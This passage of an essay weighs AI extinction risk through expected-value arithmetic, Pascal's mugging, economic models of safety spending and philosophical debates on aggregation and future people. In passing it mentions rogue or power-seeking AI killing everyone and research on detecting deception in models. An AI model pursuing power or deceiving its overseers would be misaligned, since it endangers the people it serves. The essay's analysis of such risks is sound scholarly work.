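This criticism doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. An estimate of 0.001% is also a guess, and a government that ignores the danger because nobody can measure it is in practice relying on a guess of that kind. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is no better founded than Hinton's 10% to 20%. Grace defends her survey on the modest ground that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is a real concern, even if they can't say how large it is. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the median is 5% or 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) treats 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty, and notes that people would not accept such a risk from a plane or a drug.

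Governments also take on risks that they cannot calculate, as Daniel Carpenter points out in the online magazine AI Frontiers, using the example of terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies because they had no usable record for setting a price. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires insurers to offer the cover. After a big enough attack, insurers pay the first part of their losses and the federal government pays most of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion a year.

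The example shows that a legislature can act sensibly on a danger whose probability nobody knows. It is less useful as an example of how to price such a danger, because the government charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers some of its costs afterwards, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate. This would not work for an extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. For AI, the insurance model fits disasters that leave a functioning country behind, which include most of what the Delphi panel called catastrophic.

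Even unreliable forecasts may be useful for comparisons. Suppose the experts on the standing panel overstate every risk tenfold, and the true figures for 2100 are 0.2% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Rapid progress would still be five times as dangerous. The ratio would be wrong only if their errors were proportionally larger for one future than for the other, which could easily be the case because the rapid future is much less like anything they have seen. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed adds to the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

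## What follows from multiplying probability by magnitude?

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An insurer with a 1% chance of paying out $100,000 treats that chance as a cost of $1,000. People who put catastrophic risk first often reason about AI this way because it lets them compare a definite harm to a few people with a possible harm to everyone.

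Suppose AI systems in use today kill 10,000 people a year. This figure is invented, since nobody has a real total. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so if extinction has a yearly probability of p, it accounts for 8.2 billion × p expected deaths a year. The two are equal when

p = 10,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0000012,

or about 1.2 in a million. Above that, extinction causes more expected deaths than current harms do.

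Even people who think extinction by AI is unlikely usually put its probability above this threshold. The superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 49 in a million a year, forty times the threshold. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", but current harms would outweigh it in this example only if that meant less than about one in 8,000 over a century.

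The ranking depends on the invented figure. If current harms killed a million people a year, the threshold would be 122 in a million, and the superforecasters' median would fall below it. The calculation also leaves out every harm except death, and it assumes that we may add up deaths across different people, which many philosophers dispute.

### The next programme

A funder needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference that one more unit of money or effort would make. The total size of a problem is a poor guide to this. Heart disease kills about thirty times as many people as malaria, but a charity may still save more lives by buying bed nets, because nets are cheap and they work.

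Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder can afford one of two programmes. The first is certain to save 500 people a year from current harms for ten years, or 5,000 people in all. The second lowers the chance that AI causes extinction during those ten years. They save the same expected number of lives if the second programme lowers that chance by

5,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0000006,

which is 0.00006 percentage points, or about one in 1.6 million. If the risk over the decade were 1%, the programme would have to bring it down to 0.99994%.

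This looks like a very easy target, and people who put catastrophe first often stop here without showing that the programme meets it. Nobody can observe the effect directly, because a trial that could detect it would need more than 400 billion planets in each group. Supporters have to estimate it by multiplying several guesses. They might put the risk over the decade at 1%, assume that all AI safety work together could remove a tenth of it, and assume that this programme supplies a thousandth of that work. The result is a cut of one in a million, which meets the target. If all AI safety work could remove only a hundredth of the risk, the cut is one in ten million, a sixth of the cut required. No existing evidence shows whether a tenth or a hundredth is closer to the truth.

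The programme could also increase the risk. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models better at following instructions, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money into the race to build stronger ones. If a programme has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only a tenth of that amount.

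Researchers can test whether a method detects deception in today's models, but not whether a catastrophe would have happened without it. In practice the first programme would not be certain to save 500 people a year either, but its funder could check whether it was working. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether anyone can know that a programme makes extinction less likely, since both sides agree that extinction would be worse than 5,000 deaths.

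### People who do not exist yet

So far the calculation has counted only people alive today. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, cites a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit that suggests this count is incomplete. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill 82 million more people than the first. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

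Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make existential risk an academic subject, put a number on this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, then

1,000,000,000 years × 1,000,000,000 people / 100 years = 10^16 lives.

On that figure, the second programme matches the first if it lowers the risk by 5,000 / 10^16, or 5 in 10 trillion. That is less than a millionth of the reduction needed when only living people are counted. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

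The number depends heavily on how much a future life counts. Economists usually discount future benefits by a few per cent a year. A steady population of a billion people who each live a hundred years implies ten million births a year, so a discount rate of 5% makes all of Bostrom's future lives equivalent to about 200 million present ones. But in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the government minister Andrew Leigh points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. He thinks that discounting makes sense for income and consumption but fits the survival of future generations less well.

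### Pascal's mugging

A donor who accepts Bostrom's figure would have trouble refusing some strange requests for money. Suppose it costs about $5,000 to save a child from malaria. A stranger who asks for the same amount only needs to persuade the donor that his plan lowers the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion, because on Bostrom's figure that is worth ten lives. The donor would find it hard to rule out such a small effect.

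Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In the best-known version, which Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep this promise, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him. If Pascal cares only about expected value, he has to hand over the wallet, and if he had been more doubtful, the mugger could have promised more.

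The general principle behind the mugging is called fanaticism. Given any sure benefit and any probability above zero, a fanatical theory prefers that probability of some large enough benefit to the sure one. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then offers further trades, each giving ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability. Each trade looks as good as the first, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer.

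Someone who accepts every trade and thinks the last ticket better than the first is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical. Someone who refuses at some point is timid, because they would not accept a very slight increase in risk for a larger reward, however large. The third option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these three faults.

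A common way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra lives matter less and less as the total grows. Hayden Wilkinson objects to such theories in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). If the ceiling applies to all the good in the universe, the value of saving more people depends on how much good there already is. A funder choosing between two programmes today might then need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt, although neither programme can affect them. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism, though strange, is easier to accept than the consequences of rejecting it.

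Petra Kosonen shows in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that other people can exploit anyone who simply ignores probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. Suppose such a person will get a 1.5-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, their chance of the prize is only 0.75 in a million, so they ignore it and pay a little to receive a small sure gain on heads instead. If the coin lands tails, they have paid and get nothing. If it lands heads, the chance they gave up is now 1.5 in a million, which is above their threshold, so they pay again to get it back and have paid twice for what they had at the start.

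None of these philosophers has found a solution without drawbacks. But the problem arises only when the probabilities are tiny, and in the dispute about AI they often are not. If an engineer says that a building has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this year and suggests that people leave, nobody calls it a Pascal's mugging. Hubinger's estimate is of that size. Others might doubt his number, but the objection has very little force against someone who accepts it. The objection is much stronger against someone who thinks a programme lowers the risk by one in a trillion and recommends it because 10^16 people might one day live.

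Many real decisions lie between these two. The second programme in the example has only about one chance in 1.6 million of preventing the catastrophe it targets, even if that catastrophe is quite likely. People act on probabilities of that size. An American's chance of dying on a ten-mile drive is around one in ten million, and most Americans still wear a seat belt. This is sensible partly because a person makes thousands of such drives and the small risks add up. Work on AI risk could add up too. A thousand programmes that each lowered the risk by 0.00006 percentage points would lower it by 0.06 points in total, or about one in 1,600, and a government deciding whether to fund all of them would not be dealing with a tiny probability.

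### What governments would pay to protect the living

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that the argument from future people also has a political problem. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for very small reductions in risk. It might have to build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists to stay away from slightly dangerous research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would not accept these measures, so Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, recommend that its supporters rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis when they talk to governments.

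Their own analysis uses the value of a statistical life, which is what the US transport officials' figure of $13.7 million measures. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 5/9 of that amount. Using a population of 330 million and a low value of $7 million for each life,

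0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, as if all of it came at the end, leaves $646 billion, which is enough for the package to pass easily. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pass even if only they were counted.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in every thousand. This illustrates the claim but adds no evidence for it. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, which imply a risk of about 1.85% over ten years, so the package would have to prevent about one catastrophe in nineteen.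 If the true risk is a tenth of that, the package would have to prevent more than half of all catastrophes for the same cut, which is much harder to believe.

The AI measures in the package would cost up to $10 billion, out of about $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. On their cautious assumptions, those measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. That is roughly 1/700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimates imply for a decade. A government can't prove that $10 billion of research and oversight would lower the risk by that much, but this claim is much more modest than the ones most people on either side of the dispute make.

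### How much of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks the question for a whole economy and arrives at much larger sums. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP (the total value of what an economy produces) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average yearly GDP per person.

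People can't simply buy safety at that price, because money spent on reducing the risk may not reduce it. Jones therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending. If s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%, and the value of a life to be 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these three figures gives 1.8%.

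In Jones's full model, the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33% of them, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures don't count future people. When he adds a future generation the size of the present population, the 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

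The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. Jones puts the average American's annual consumption at $56,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $88,000. Each person's risk of death would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but the cost from only one. If the cost covers all ten years, the optimal spending under the same equations is zero for a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP a year for a 5% risk.

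The average of 8.1% comes from the same equations, so it is probably too high as well. Politicians have begun to use the result, and Leigh cited a figure above 8% in his May 2026 lecture. Jones is still right that people who care only about their own lives could rationally pay a great deal to avoid a risk of a few per cent. But the amount can range from nothing to trillions of dollars a year depending on whether the risk is 1% or 5%, and the surveys and panels do not establish which is closer.

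### Would the benefits be worth the risk?

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether people should want it at all. In their model, AI that takes over all work and decisions raises economic growth from 1.75% a year to perhaps 30%, but there is some probability p that it kills everyone at once. Someone who cares equally about all people should accept the gamble if

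(1 − p) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

The answer depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the wellbeing that comes from consuming an amount C,

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ measures aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When θ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so even unimaginable wealth adds only a limited amount and people have less reason to bet their lives on it.

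The acceptable risk depends heavily on θ. With growth of 30% and a yearly discount rate of 3%, people should accept an extinction risk of up to about 45% if θ is 1. The limit falls to 0.28% if θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and to about 0.001% if θ is 2. The highest limit is about 40,000 times the lowest, although all three values of θ fall within the range that economists have estimated from people's behaviour.

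The result also depends heavily on C, which measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. When θ is 1.5, someone that rich already has more than 99% of the wellbeing that the formula allows, so faster growth can add almost nothing. If people today consumed 50 times the minimum, the same equations would give a tolerable risk of about 9% rather than 0.28%. Their warning against building such AI is therefore much less robust than it looks.

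Their estimates of what people would pay for safety are less sensitive to this. If θ is 1, people who already had safe AI and 30% growth would give up 87.5% of their consumption forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With consumption at 50 times the minimum, they would still give up about 75%. These figures are less extraordinary than they sound, because an economy growing at 30% would make up for a loss of 87.5% in about seven years.

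Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but their calculation puts a price on removing the danger completely, which nobody can offer to do. Unlike Jones, they don't include a term for how much safety a given amount of money buys. Without one, the calculation shows that extinction would be a very great loss, but a government can't use it to judge whether the next billion dollars of research would be well spent.

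### What if the danger never goes away?

David Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking AI bear on the probability of a catastrophe, but he has also challenged the magnitude. People who think the risk of extinction is high usually also think that lowering it is enormously valuable. He argues that the first belief undermines the second unless the danger will soon pass.

His argument uses a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that each century humanity survives is worth v and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is worth v / r, counting this century. With a risk of 20% a century, the figure in *High risk low reward*, that is only five centuries' worth, because a humanity saved from extinction now would probably die out in a later disaster.

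The value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is the fall in risk multiplied by the value of the future that it protects:

(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v.

The r cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. That is still a great deal, but far less than 10^16 lives. A programme that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less the more dangerous later centuries are.

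Suppose each future century in the example contains 8.2 billion people, another invented figure. With a constant risk of 20%, the expected number of future lives is about 41 billion. Counting future people then makes the second programme's target only five times easier to meet than if only the living were counted.

| Lives at stake | Number | Cut in the ten-year risk that equals saving 5,000 people |
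|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Expected lives with a constant 20% risk each century | 41 billion | 1 in 8.2 million |
| A 1% chance of Bostrom's future | 10^14 | 1 in 20 billion |
| Bostrom's future for certain | 10^16 | 1 in 2 trillion |

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes the related criticism that calculations such as Bostrom's often treat the risk over the whole future as a single quantity that people today can lower. A programme usually affects only the risk during the next few decades. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than two in a million per century. Anyone who uses the 10^16 figure is assuming that later generations will keep the risk that low.

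The other two mistakes are to ignore background risk and to neglect population dynamics. Saving humanity from AI saves it for the long run only if nuclear war or a pandemic doesn't destroy it later. Bostrom's figure also depends on the population staying at a billion or more for a billion years. Birth rates in most of the world are already too low to keep the population steady, and the United Nations expects the world population to start falling before the end of this century. Thorstad concludes that correcting the three mistakes lowers the value of reducing existential risk far below the leading estimates. In economics, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) takes a similar view, arguing that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it.

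The usual objection to Thorstad's conclusion is that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about a million years. Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even a small chance of it is enough. To cancel out the value of a vast future, a person would have to be almost certain that the risk will never get close to zero, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure. As the table shows, a 1% chance of Bostrom's future still leaves 10^14 expected lives. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly faults Thorstad for not considering that his model might be wrong, and prefers the work of Christian Tarsney, who allows for many possible levels of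 long-run risk.

This is a good reply to the claim that the expected value of the future is modest, but it doesn't help much with a practical decision. A programme that qualifies only because it might lower the risk by one in 20 billion depends on a tiny probability of a vast benefit, so the donor faces the same problem as with the mugger. Thorstad's argument also doesn't affect the case for protecting people alive today, because the dangers of the year 2500 don't change what their lives are worth.

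AI also complicates the idea of a time of perils. A main reason people give for expecting the risk to fall is that a superintelligent system that shared human aims could protect humanity from pandemics, wars and other AI systems for as long as it lasted. On that view, making AI safe would be worth far more than preventing a nuclear war, because it would lower the risk in every later century too. But someone who relies on this argument has to believe that AI could become powerful enough to remove nearly every other danger, that people can make it safe, and that it will stay safe for thousands of years.

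## Should one person's death be weighed against the welfare of future billions?

Expected-value calculations add up benefits and harms to different people. Philosophers call this aggregation, and they disagree about when it is legitimate. Someone who rejects it can accept any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe and still deny that the welfare of a vast future population outweighs the life of one person who is dying now.

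### The case for adding up

If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, nearly everyone would send it to the five. Full aggregation extends this reasoning to harms of every size, so enough small harms can outweigh a large one.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) extends this to people who do not exist yet by comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The comparison separates two things that are bad about extinction: everyone alive dies, and nobody comes after them. Someone who cares only about the deaths should think the second war slightly worse than the first. Parfit's judgment that it is much worse depends on also caring about what would have come afterwards.

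In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom supposed that people could one day settle around the stars of our local group of galaxy clusters, with about ten billion people to each star. Every second of delay would then lose about 100 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of developing technology quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would lose only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point.

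Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill turned this kind of reasoning into a general position, strong longtermism. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, reports that they expect at least 100 trillion future people on a very conservative calculation. In one of their examples, a billion dollars spent on AI safety lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. With 100 trillion people to come, that is worth

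100 trillion × 0.00001 = 1 billion lives,

or one life for each dollar.

Greaves and MacAskill make two claims, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is that in many important decisions, the option that most improves the far future does the most good. The second is that we are obliged to choose that option, because the stakes are so high and we would sacrifice comparatively little. Curran grants the first claim for the sake of argument and disputes the second.

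### The separateness of persons

People often accept pain now for a greater benefit later, as they do at the dentist. This makes sense because the same person gets both. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one such person. They let one person's gain make up for another's loss, although the loser gets nothing. In his view, this overlooks what philosophers call the separateness of persons. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point that if two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, nobody in the room suffers 2x.

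Two toothaches can be worse than one even if nobody feels both. A dentist with time to treat either one patient or two others, each in the same pain, has a reason to treat the two, and doesn't need to imagine one patient with a double toothache to see it. The separateness of persons helps explain why many headaches are not like a death, but it is less clear why it should stop us from counting equal harms.

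John Taurek argued against adding up different people's losses to decide whom to save. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs the whole dose or five people who each need a fifth of it. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, since none of the five stands to lose more than the one does. The obvious objection is that he would also have to toss a coin between one person and five million, which hardly anyone can accept.

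Even so, a government might be able to use Taurek's outlook to justify preparing for catastrophes, a suggestion that Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, credits to the philosopher Michael Otsuka. Before people know which group they will be in, a policy of saving the larger number gives each of them a better chance of survival. Each person therefore has their own reason to want the policy, and nobody has to add up lives across people.

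In T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on a technician in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon says they should do so, however many millions are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is right if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. Rescuers who apply it compare the technician's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no single viewer's is nearly as serious.

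Unlike Taurek, Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equally strong complaints, so he can justify sending the lifeboat to the five. His theory has more trouble when one harm is only somewhat worse than another. Francis points out that someone who rejects aggregation can't hold that preventing a million people from each breaking one leg matters more than preventing one person from breaking both.

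Alex Voorhoeve's 2014 account of limited aggregation is meant to avoid both problems. On this account, we add up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A claim is strong enough if a person could justifiably put it ahead of a stranger's greater need. You may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to have a headache. Enough lost legs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

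This view fits most people's judgements well, but it can rank options in a circle. Suppose a hospital can prevent one death, a thousand lost legs or a billion broken fingers. The legs outweigh the death, and the fingers outweigh the legs. But a broken finger is too minor to count against a death, so the death outweighs the fingers, and every option loses to another. Van Gils argues that views of this kind work only when no more than two groups have competing claims. A government dividing its budget usually faces claims from many more groups.

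### People who might never be born

Rawls, Taurek, Scanlon and Voorhoeve limit how we add up claims. Person-affecting views instead limit whose welfare we count, holding that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

The difference is clearest when nobody dies early. Suppose everyone freely decided not to have children, and humanity ended after the last of them had lived a full and pleasant life. Narveson saw nothing wrong with this, whereas the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had written in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Someone with a person-affecting view could still object if the last generation suffered, for example because old people had nobody to look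 after them or because much of their work seemed pointless without successors.

Parfit raised the most serious difficulty for such views, the non-identity problem. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, so that life there is much harder in two hundred years. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so everyone living there by then is someone who would never have existed under a more careful policy. Their lives are hard but still worth living, so the policy isn't worse for any of them, and a strict person-affecting view can't explain why it was wrong.

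In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that the non-identity problem matters less than many philosophers assume. She argues that even if future people can have complaints just as living people can, most of those complaints would be very weak, because we can rarely do more than slightly improve any one future person's chances.

### A small chance of death for everyone

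To compare complaints one at a time, we have to decide how strong a complaint about a risk is. Johann Frick discounts the harm a person might suffer by the chance that it won't happen. Philosophers call this the ex ante approach because it is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

Rüger explains this with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second. Frick concludes that we can justify the second vaccine to every child, although about a thousand will die. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail for a thousand children whose names we knew, because each of them could object to certain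 death.

The same reasoning favours identified victims over statistical ones. In one example, a miner called Jones is trapped underground. The money for his rescue could instead pay for safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has a complaint as strong as his. With a thousand other miners, the work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick admits that his theory then "goes too far". He would add a separate concern for people's overall wellbeing. Rüger suspects that a theory that needs this kind of help has little value of its own.

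Rüger's strongest example against Frick involves a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass is thick enough to stop a bullet but will crack and scar the people inside. If we can see which hostage is in the weak box, Frick's theory protects her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Rüger supposes that the scars take away a twentieth of a person's wellbeing. On a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, each hostage then has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's theory therefore permits him to kill the person in the weak box, just because we can't see who it is.

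Curran applies these ideas to AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients, or fund AI safety research in a country of 100 million people. Everyone in the country faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same AI catastrophe, and the research would halve it. On average it would save

100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives.

Full aggregation therefore favours the research. On the ex ante approach, each patient's complaint is against almost certain death and everyone else's is against a one-in-two-million risk, so the philanthropist should treat the patients.

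The main alternative is the ex post approach, which considers the people who would end up harmed, whoever they turn out to be. This approach seems to favour the research, because fifty deaths are worse than ten. But Curran points out that no possible outcome involves fifty deaths. The catastrophe either kills all 100 million people or doesn't happen, and the research will almost certainly save nobody. If each person faced a separate risk instead, the philanthropist could expect about fifty people to survive because of the research, and could tell the ten patients so. Curran argues that without this justification, the ex post approach also favours the patients.

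Curran recognises that many readers will take this as a reason to reject such theories. In an example from her chapter on future people, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million inhabitants of a city. A government can protect the city, which would save 5,000 lives on average, or pay to cure one patient in another city. The same reasoning seems to require it to cure the patient, which most people would consider negligent. Curran answers that a government can justify a programme of disaster protection, since disasters are frequent enough that the programme will probably save someone eventually. This argument might also justify protection against AI-assisted attacks on power grids, which could happen repeatedly, but it doesn't help with extinction, which can happen only once.

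Francis argues that we should protect the larger group even in a case like Curran's. Suppose we can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk that eight million New Yorkers will all die. The usual ex ante and ex post versions of limited aggregation both imply that we should save the Texans. Now suppose a lottery is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and we can either stop it or save one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker's risk is again one in ten thousand, so the ex ante approach would require us to save Ted and let 800 people die, which Francis considers plainly wrong.

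As a solution, Francis proposes that a claim to avoid a small risk of death should always count against a claim to avoid certain death. It weighs less because the risk is small, but we may add such claims together. The New Yorkers' claims then outweigh the Texans', because 800 expected deaths are worse than 100.

Zameska defends some priority for identified victims in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Contractualists have to justify their actions to actual people. The dying patient is an actual person, while the catastrophe may turn out to have no victims. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live with. This would give everyone who lives under a threat from AI some complaint, even if nothing ever happened to them.

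The answer depends heavily on how large the risk is. To show that tiny risks don't count, Curran describes a man called Harry who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. Harry must cross to help, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people would probably let him refuse if the chance were one in ten, which is close to Hubinger's estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade. If that estimate is right, and a treaty could remove nearly all of the risk, each living person would have a claim to the treaty that counts under Voorhoeve's test. Together, these 8.2 billion claims would easily outweigh those of ten patients.

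A single research grant might lower the risk by only one in a million, which would make each person's claim to it too weak to count. Limited aggregation could therefore support the treaty but not the grant. This is awkward because a large reduction in risk may consist of many small ones.

### What each view recommends

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is about 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future people instead of those alive today raises it to 10 billion. He treats both figures with caution because the probability is so small.

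The table uses his risk for the first comparison, in which we can either save one person from certain death or remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from everyone alive. In the second, we can either save that person or prevent a future in which everyone else lives a full life but nobody is ever born again.

| View | One death now, or a small risk to everyone alive? | One death now, or no future people? |
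|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's welfare, including that of possible future people (Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill) | Remove the risk | Make sure there are future people |
| Add up welfare, but only for people who exist or will exist anyway | Remove the risk | Save the one |
| Numbers do not count (Taurek) | Probably save the one | Save the one |
| Compare complaints singly, discounted by probability (Frick) | Save the one, though Frick's added concern for wellbeing would probably reverse this | Save the one |
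| Add up only claims that are strong enough (Voorhoeve), with risk treated as Curran does | Save the one | Save the one |
| Add up only claims that are strong enough, with risk treated as Francis does | Remove the risk | Save the one |

The answers in the last column are based on the assumptions that people who never exist have no claims and that a childless future would not make living people much worse off. Someone who accepts limited aggregation but also has a separate concern for humanity's future could answer differently.

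### Extinction would also kill the living

Only the view in the first row puts future people ahead of the dying person, but some other views would still favor removing the risk to everyone alive. An AI that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion people who already exist, including about two billion children, and a person-affecting view counts all of those deaths. Rejecting longtermism therefore removes one reason to prioritize extinction risk, but people still have the more ordinary reason that they do not want AI to kill them or their families.

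This is why Häggström now calls longtermism "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. Critics can still say that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, but then they are disputing the probability, not the value of future people.

Häggström also describes a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked eight billion people for permission to put them at risk.

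Theories based on individual complaints may treat building a dangerous AI system differently from Curran's example, in which a philanthropist who did not create the danger is only choosing whom to help. A company that builds such a system imposes a risk on others, and each of them can object unless they stand to gain enough from it. Someone could therefore think both that a hospital should get money before AI safety researchers do and that nobody should be allowed to build the system.

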